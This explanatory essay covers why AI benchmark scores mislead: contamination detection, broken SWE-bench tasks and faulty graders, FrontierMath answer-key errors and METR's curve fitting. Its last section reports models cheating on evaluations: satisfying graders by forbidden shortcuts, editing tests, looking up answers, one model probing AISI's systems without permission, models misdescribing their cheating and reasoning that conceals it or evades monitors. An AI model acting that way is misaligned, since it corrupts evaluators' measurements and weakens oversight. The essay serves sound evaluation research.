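Statistical tests meant to detect contamination across a whole benchmark have a poor record. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three of them on 25 models, and they gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

The three methods failed for different reasons. LLM Dataset Inference compares a model's word probabilities on the suspect text with those on similar text it was certainly not trained on. It was right in 28 of 32 trials when suitable unseen text was available, but it raised false alarms when the two texts differed in other respects. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text. It was right in only 12 of the same 32 trials because 2,000 documents were too few for it to learn from. CoDeC checks whether adding an example from the same dataset makes the model less confident. It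 was right in 16 of the 32 because it gave high scores both to text the models had trained on and to closely matched text they had not.

According to Landgrebe and Smith, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies in *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* and likewise judged no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith have a stake in the matter because they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but the trials by Zarzecki and colleagues support the same conclusion.

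A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for how many items an evaluator must check to have an 80% chance of detecting a leak, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

*n* ≈ (2.486 / (*a* × *e*))²

Here *a* is the share of items that leaked. The detector's strength, *e*, is the gap between its average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. A detector with a strength of 0.5 needs about 155 items to find a leak of 40% of them, and about 2,500 to find a leak of 10%. On a 200-item test, it could reliably find only leaks of at least 35%.

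These figures are rough. In tests by Shihab and colleagues, the formula's sample sizes failed in all nine settings that had passed the preliminary checks, so an evaluator should simulate the planned test before relying on it. The type of leak also affects how easily a test can detect it. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 test items, with four copies of each, and found that exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then copies with shuffled words. The paraphrases that an overlap search misses are therefore also harder for statistical tests to detect.

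In the worked example, suppose the evaluator runs a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and finds nothing. If the detector catches half of all leaks, the chance of a leak falls from 25% to 15%, and the probability that a passing model is capable rises from 67% to 76%. If it catches 95% of leaks, the chance of a leak falls below 2%, and the probability that the model is capable rises to 92%. To be 90% sure that the model is capable, the evaluator needs a detector that catches about 90% of leaks, and few outsiders could show that their detector catches that many.

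Developers are better placed to check for contamination because they can search their own training data, but they seldom report doing so. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine 38 documents, including model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 21% mentioned a control against direct leaks at all, and only 5% fully described one. Angulo and colleagues want developers to be able to answer "unknown", provided that they say whether the question is impossible to check, nobody checked it, or the answer is confidential. That would be more useful than silence, because each reason should change a reader's estimate of the risk differently.

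### Estimating the score without the leaked items

If a detector can identify individual leaked items, the evaluator can remove them and score the rest. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 200 items, and the detector flags 80 items as leaked. The model answers 76 of those correctly (95%) and 84 of the other 120, so the estimate without the flagged items is 70%.

Since this estimate comes from only 120 items, it is less precise than the original score. Its standard error is

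√(0.70 × 0.30 / 120) = 0.042

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 62% to 78%. The more items the detector flags, the wider the interval. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that a check during the evaluation of GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks. If that happened to this test, at most 20 items would remain, and the interval around 70% would stretch from about 50% to 90%.

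It would be a mistake to conclude that leaks added ten points to the score. That is true only if the model would have scored 70% on the flagged items without the leak, and those items may be easier than the rest. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer people copy them. They offer no measurements, but the explanation is plausible. If the model would have scored 85% on the flagged items without any leak, its clean score on the whole test would be

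0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 70% = 76%

The leak would then have added four points, and removing the flagged items would have overcorrected by six. If the flagged items were harder than the rest, the correction would be too small. A model that would have scored 50% on them without the leak would have a clean score of 62%.

The evaluator can check the difficulty of the flagged items with a similar model whose training ended before the test came out. If that model scores 80% on the flagged items and 65% on the rest, the flagged items are about 15 points easier, which suggests the first model would have scored about 85% on them without having seen them. This estimate is approximate because different items may be hard for different models, but it is much better than assuming the two groups are equally difficult.

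The choice of detector can cause the same error. A detector based on unusual confidence will tend to flag questions that are easy for the model, whether or not they leaked. Removing those questions would lower the score even if none had leaked.

Missed leaks have the opposite effect, because the leaked items that remain still inflate the score. If 20 of the 120 unflagged items had also leaked, and the model got 19 of them right, it answered only 65 of the 100 clean items correctly, so the clean estimate should be 65% rather than 70%.

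The interval of 62% to 78% does not account for any of these errors. They may well be large, because flagging single items is harder than judging a whole benchmark. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a review of 50 papers, tested three assumptions behind item-level methods and found that methods based on them could do no better than random guessing on pretraining data. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining several detectors leaves fewer leaked items in the test, but Gallus found that it barely helped with his mathematics problems. An evaluator should at least repeat the estimate with a second detector and report both results if they differ.

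### The case of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped make the standard test of coding ability. The benchmark has 500 problems, each based on a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 from an older one, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

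OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

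They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem described a single bug, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests covered all of them. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

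OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that one model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

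To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to find out what each model had memorized. A second model graded the answers. In the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identification number.

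These examples leave little doubt that all three models were trained on some of the problems. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 each model had memorized, so nobody can calculate a clean score from the audit. Together, the two flaws make comparisons between models especially unreliable. Unfair tests reject good solutions from a model that was never trained on the official fix, while a model that has memorized the fix can supply the function name or extra feature the tests require. Part of the difference between two scores may therefore reflect what the models have memorized.

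Small gains are the least trustworthy. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 30 problems, about as many as the 31 near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. Earlier models may have solved some of those 31 too, so memory may not explain the whole rise, but it could explain much of it. Contamination does far less to weaken the claim that these models can fix many real bugs, because a model would still have solved hundreds of problems without those 31.

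OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Using its questioning method, OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model recited a complete fix. Landgrebe and Smith note that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They add that the newer problems are longer and harder, so the gap does not measure contamination. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later audit found serious problems in about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

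### Results that survive a leak

A failure remains strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a leak rarely makes a model do worse. Altered questions are a partial exception, because a model that has memorized the original may give the old answer despite the change.

How much contamination matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from a high score. If a developer has said it will add safeguards at 60%, the result on the 200-item test triggers them with or without the flagged items, since even the lower end of the interval for the unflagged items is 62%. If the safeguards apply from 90%, the model falls short even with the leaked items included, and the developer should worry about weak elicitation instead. How easy the flagged items were matters only if the threshold is somewhere in between, such as 75%. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who are sceptical about AI, accept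 that a contaminated score cannot show that an ability is absent.

For dangerous knowledge, it may not matter that a model memorised the answers. Someone who wants to make a weapon does not care whether the model worked out a missing step or remembered it from a published paper. Angulo and colleagues usefully count earlier access to the information as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score without the ability that the evaluator claims to measure. Recalled answers are therefore evidence that a model can supply dangerous facts, but not that it can solve new problems in a laboratory.

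The same distinction applies to hacking. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) notes that many security benchmarks use public databases of known software flaws. A model that remembers those flaws could help someone attack unpatched computers, but its score would be weak evidence of whether it could discover a flaw that nobody has reported.

Memorised answers can also exaggerate how much dangerous knowledge a model has. Evaluators use the score on a 200-question test to estimate how much the model knows of a much larger body of knowledge. A model that has memorised the test may know those 200 answers and little else, and if it has learned only that the answer to question 12 is C, it may know nothing useful. A model that learned the answers from the scientific papers behind the test has probably learned much of the papers' other content too. Its score is then a fair estimate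 of the hazard, even though Angulo and colleagues would call the score contaminated if the test were meant to measure reasoning.

Evaluators can usually tell these cases apart by asking new questions about the same material. They can remove the answer options, ask for the information as a malicious user would, and follow up on whatever the model leaves out. If the model still gives correct and usable answers, the developer should treat the knowledge as a real capability, however the model acquired it. If it doesn't, the original score is mainly evidence that the model had seen the test.

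## Faulty tasks and faulty graders

A model that has never seen the questions can still get the wrong score if a task is impossible or the grader makes mistakes. SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI once recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, has examples of both. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from a project called flipt, whose developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The benchmark copied their tests from before they fixed the mistake. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test only accepts "false", and a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

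Some faults lower scores, while others raise them, such as when a test checks only part of a feature and so passes incomplete work. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the average score without regrading every run.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some patients and gives false alarms for some healthy people. Their correction also works for graders. The false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The recorded passes are a mixture of correct and wrong solutions:

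observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs, and the grader rejects 15% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The true pass rate is then

(0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69

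If the developer has promised extra safeguards at 65%, the recorded score falls short of the threshold and the corrected score exceeds it.

The same grader would overstate a weak model's pass rate. A recorded 10% corrects to about 6%, because most of that model's solutions are wrong and the grader accepts some of them. With these error rates, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out at a true pass rate of 25%. A perfect model would score 85%, and one that solved nothing would score 5%.

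Even a small false-positive rate can greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. In the earlier cyber example, with a 40% chance of a poor harness, a pass made the evaluator 93% sure that the model was capable. With this grader, an incapable model would pass 6.6% of the time instead of 2%, and a pass would leave the evaluator only 77% sure. The probability that the model is capable after a failure changes much less, rising from 16% to 18%.

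### How precise the corrected score is

If the 60% comes from 200 independent runs, its 95% interval is 53% to 67%. The correction divides by 0.80, which stretches the interval to between 60% and 77%. That still treats the grader's error rates as exact, although someone has to estimate them, usually by having experts regrade a sample. Their uncertainty adds to the standard error (SE) of the corrected score:

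SE² = [(SE of observed rate)² + (*t* × SE of false-negative rate)² + ((1 − *t*) × SE of false-positive rate)²] / *D*²

Here *t* is the corrected pass rate, 0.69, and *D* is the correction's denominator, 0.80. If the experts checked 100 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones, the interval widens to between 58% and 79%. If they checked only 20 of each, it widens to between about 52% and 85%. The false-negative rate matters more here than the false-positive rate because the model solves most of the tasks.

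The evaluator may not need a precise estimate to make a decision. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the corrected score is above 65% whenever the grader rejects more than about 10% of correct solutions, so the evaluator can check whether it rejects that many. The interval also assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent, but they are not when a model repeatedly attempts a task with a wrong answer key.

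An overall error rate is not enough to correct a score, because the correction depends on how many errors were wrong passes and how many were wrong failures. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that an audit by Datacurve, which was launching a rival benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the runs it reviewed. If a third of all verdicts behind a 60% score were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 27%, if every error were a wrong pass, to 93%, if every error were a wrong failure.

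### Wrong answer keys

When evaluators can identify the faulty tasks, repairing them is better than applying an average correction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, repaired faulty tasks in FrontierMath, its set of several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the answer key.

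In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, addressing errors in 42% of them. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, earlier human checks had put the share needing correction at about one in 20. Anyone who relied on those checks would have underestimated the error rate by a factor of about eight.

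The errors mostly lower models' scores. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so wrong solutions rarely match the key by luck, but an error in the key always causes a correct solution to be marked wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* likewise reports that the audit raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

According to Digital Applied, GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Excluding the two public problems, that is a rise from about 17 of 48 problems to about 30 of 41. Removing faulty problems alone would have raised the score to at most 41%. Epoch also corrected 12 problems in this tier, but the corrections could explain nearly all of the remaining rise only if GPT-5.5 had previously received no credit for any of the 12 and then solved them all. The two scores date from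 different months, so some of the rise may have come from different settings or luck.

### Broken tasks that models pass anyway

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two further reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, then a researcher made the final judgement, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

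Most of the faults make correct work fail. These include overly strict tests and unstated requirements, which OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified, and instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The exception is tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put it at 4.1%.

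Models can pass broken tasks, so an evaluator can't correct a score by dividing it by the share of sound tasks. Dividing the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, by 70% gives an impossible 115%. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, but the best model passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for about 69 of those. In the others, the model must have met a requirement that was missing or misleading, perhaps by guessing or, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, by remembering the original fix.

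The model's score on the sound tasks could therefore be anything from 70%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%. Task-by-task results and a list of the broken tasks would determine the exact score. The evidence for improvement is much stronger. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of about 417 tasks. Even if all 249 broken tasks contributed to that gain, at least 168 of the additional passes were on sound tasks.

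### What a review of failures can find

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents had been browsing the web, filling in business records or operating desktop software. Two language models judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure.

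Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work. The other seven tasks were broken. One asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery, and others depended on search engines that had stopped working or required proof that the user was human.

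The interval accounts only for sampling error. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share judged to be wrongly marked as failures ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the judge. The judges also missed more errors when they lacked the screenshots. Without them, one language model found eight grader errors instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, had no wrongly failed runs among its 24, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate as high as about 12%.

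The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, not of correct solutions, so it can't be used as the false-negative rate in the correction formula. Suppose a model has a recorded pass rate of 60%, and its failures resemble those in the audit. The grader errors, 10.7% of its failures, become passes and add 4.3 points. The runs on broken tasks, 4.7% of its failures, are excluded because they don't show whether the model can do the task. The adjusted score is about 66%, whereas using 15.3% as the false-negative rate would give 71%.

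The share of recorded failures that are actually correct solutions also changes with the model's ability. If a grader rejects 15% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones, that share is about 4% for a model that truly solves 20% of the tasks and 59% for a model that solves 90%. A grader that seems accurate when models are weak can therefore produce mostly false failures once they are strong.

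Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not find wrong passes, because they sampled only failures. In the 60% example, if 7% of the recorded passes were wrong, those passes would cancel the 4.3 points gained by correcting grader errors.

Another study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), suggests how common doubtful passes can be. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which is the correction formula with a false-negative rate of 32% and no false positives. The adjusted approval rate was still 24 percentage points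 below the automated pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% figure comes from only 47 changes and has an interval of about 55% to 81%. A raw approval rate of 34% could therefore become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment, and METR left this uncertainty out of its intervals. Whether the rejected changes count as wrong passes depends on the claim being made. Some failed to fix the bug or broke other code, which undermines the claim that the model can fix bugs. Others were just badly written, which weakens only the claim that a project could use the code as it stands. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback.

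### Mistakes in the analysis

A score can also be wrong when every task and every verdict is right. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to results from about 230 tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

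The mistake affected strong and weak models differently. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% among the longest ones, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer tasks. A weak model's curve crosses 50% among the short tasks, and flattening it tends to move that point to even shorter ones. The penalty therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models.

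Even with the corrected method, better results can lower a model's score. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those few failures had been making the fitted curve shallower.

METR also estimated how much other reasonable choices would change the 50% horizons of recent models.

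| Source of uncertainty | Likely effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the test includes | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually little change, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the estimated length of tasks | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |

Task lengths are especially unreliable for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other lengths are estimates, and METR calculates that only 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. METR probably overestimated many of the tasks with the longest estimates, which makes the best models' time horizons too long.

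Most of these choices push the estimate down, so they do not cancel out. When METR adjusted for errors in task length and tried four curves on Opus 4.6, it got horizons between about 6.8 and 7.9 hours, compared with the published 12. METR warns against relying heavily on these figures, and most of the alternatives it tried stayed within its very wide published intervals. Still, the 12-hour estimate is not clear evidence that the model has passed a ten-hour threshold.

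### When a comparison survives a shared error

Two models that face the same grader may still be in the right order even if both scores are wrong. If the grader's error rates are the same for both, the difference between their recorded scores is

observed difference = true difference × (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

With the grader from the first example, a true lead of ten points appears as eight points. The better model still tends to score higher, but small leads are harder to distinguish from chance.

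A faulty grader can change the ranking of two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A truly solves 70% of the tasks and model B solves 66%. The grader accepts 5% of wrong solutions from either, but rejects 15% of A's correct solutions and only 5% of B's, perhaps because B's answers better match the grader's expected format. A then scores 61% and B scores 64%. In METR's study of code changes, GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. A grader that ignores code quality would therefore overrate GPT-5 relative to those models if the aim is to compare how useful their code is.

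Rates of progress are less reliable than rankings. METR applied the same penalty on steep curves to every model, but the penalty exaggerated the growth in time horizons because its effect depended on a model's ability. METR also found that maintainers' approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so the evidence that the gap is widening is weak.

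A stable ranking is also weak evidence of whether any model has crossed a threshold. FrontierMath's rankings stayed much the same after the corrections, but a developer with a threshold of 50% on Tier 4 would have placed GPT-5.5 well below it in April and well above it in June. Comparing scores across versions of a test can also mislead, even when the errors affected every model. Comparing GPT-5.5's 35% on the old problems with another model's 56% on the corrected ones would suggest that the other model was better, although GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on the corrected set.

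## Runs in which the model broke the rules

CAISI runs a private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can attack web applications. In one task, the model has to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead flooded the server with random data until it went down. The grader recorded a pass because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

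Evaluators call this cheating but define it slightly differently. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's overview of CAISI's findings, defines it as any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how evaluators implemented it. AISI counts actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. Neither definition requires intent to deceive. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that a measurement is invalid if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

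### What a forbidden shortcut shows

GPT-4o's pass shows that it could take that server offline by a cruder method than exploiting the flaw. It does not show whether the model could exploit the flaw, because a model that is able to do a task may still take an easier route.

Suppose the model in the earlier cyber example, which had a 30% chance of being capable, passes by taking a forbidden shortcut. If capable and incapable models take the shortcut equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. Incapable models probably take it more often, because they can't pass the intended way. If they take it in 30% of runs and capable models take it in 10%, the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and the probability falls to 12.5%. If the model had followed the rules on a sound test, a failure would have lowered the probability from 30% to 4%, and a pass would have raised it to 95%. Recording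 the shortcut as an ordinary pass therefore distorts the estimate much more than recording it as an ordinary failure.

Whether a capability the model showed by breaking the rules matters depends on the claim being made. Attackers do not follow an evaluator's rules, so a shortcut that would also work outside the test may deserve to count. For example, flooding a server is a real form of attack, but finding a published walkthrough for a hacking puzzle does not help anyone break into a company. Exploiting a fault in the test software is harder to classify, because the fault exists only in the test but finding and exploiting it may take considerable skill. An evaluator making a claim about that skill should test it directly.

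### Rare successes in CAISI's logs

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in transcripts from its past evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. Three language models read each transcript with the grader's verdict and the intended solution, and rated their confidence in any cheating they found on a scale of 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every case in which cheating had produced a pass.

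| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs passed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (private version) | Causing the required effect without the intended flaw | 4.8% |

In the first two rows, the model looked up the answer during the test. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen with questions written after the model's release. In the other two, the model exploited a weakness in the grader. All four figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases.

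The rates behind these averages vary widely by model and task. The 0.2% is five passes, all by o4-mini, or 1% of the 498 tasks it attempted. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. A low overall rate is therefore weak evidence that the results for any one model or task are sound.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but CAISI found no guess that succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, which the scoring system restores before it grades the work. A model can therefore attempt to cheat often and still get an accurate score.

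Other evaluators have found larger effects. CAISI cites Scale AI, which caught models searching for benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models could no longer use the site for legitimate purposes.

In some of CAISI's own cases, the model broke no rule it had been given. The instructions for Cybench did not forbid looking up answers, and those for CVE-Bench did not require the model to use the specified flaw. Unclear rules like these penalise a model that follows the evaluator's unstated intent. Another CVE-Bench rule was too strict. It banned looking up any further information about the flaw, although human researchers would often download the source code to study it. Excessive rules can make every model look less capable than it is. CAISI's *Practices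 for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how it rewrote these rules, took its coding tests offline and limited cyber tests to approved websites.

### Five models in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models in its study sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

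Many of these attempts would not have changed a score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. As far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated the results, but it would not know about cheating that both the software and the reviewers missed.

AISI found the attempts with a monitor, a language model that read each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how many attempts it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. If the monitor caught 80% of attempts and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 18%. The monitor may catch a smaller share of actual attempts than of the test examples, because people probably identify the more obvious cases.

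AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a great deal. But CAISI cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The researchers used versions of benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, which may explain the difference.

Rates also vary widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's cheating rate on one test to correct a score on another.

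AISI also describes a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The run is evidence that the model will sometimes attack systems it has no permission to access, but it can't be used to judge the skill the task was meant to measure, because the task had no solution.

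Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. The models in AISI's study did not reliably mention their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged what they had done but called it permitted, possibly because they misunderstood the rules.

Reading a model's visible reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which decides for itself when to reason in writing, wrote out no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. If honest runs never contain such signs and AISI's attempt rates are correct, finding nothing suspicious in Sol's reasoning would lower the chance that a run contains cheating from 12.6% to 5.5%. For Opus 4.7, the chance would fall only from 9.1% to 8.0%.

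A model's reasoning is still useful when it reveals a forbidden plan. AISI, for example, saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. But reading the reasoning may be becoming a weaker check. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Reviewers therefore have to examine the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

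### Three ways to count the runs

Once reviewers have found the rule-breaking runs, they have to decide how to score them. Suppose a model's 100 runs consist of 50 passes and 30 failures that followed the rules, and 20 passes that broke them.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Calculation | Pass rate | Honest passes this assumes among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50/100 | 50% | 0 |
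| Discard | 50/80 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| Count as successes | 70/100 | 70% | 20 |

The evaluator wants to know what the model would have scored if the shortcuts had not existed. Let *q* be the share of the 20 runs that it would then have passed:

honest pass rate = (50 + 20 × *q*) / 100

Since *q* is between 0 and 1, the honest pass rate is between 50% and 70%. Discarding the runs gives the right answer only if *q* is 62.5%, the pass rate on the other 80. This method therefore assumes that the affected tasks are as easy for the model as the rest.

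That assumption is often wrong. If the model takes shortcuts mainly when stuck, the affected tasks are harder than average. With a *q* of 20%, the honest pass rate would be 54%, and discarding the rule-breaking runs would overstate it by 8.5 points. If the model takes shortcuts on easy tasks to save effort, and *q* is 90%, the honest pass rate would be 68%. Discarding runs can also change what the test covers. If the 100 runs consist of ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and all 20 rule-breaking runs are on the two longest tasks, the 62.5% covers only the eight shorter tasks.

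The limits of 50% and 70% hold only if reviewers have classified the other 80 runs correctly. If they missed five rule-breaking passes among the 50 that seemed honest, the lower limit drops to 45%. The upper limit can be wrong too, because a model may fail a run by trying a shortcut that doesn't work. If this happened in ten of the 30 failures, and the model could have passed those runs honestly, the upper limit rises to 80%. Failed shortcuts were common in CAISI's logs, so evaluators should check failed runs for them too.

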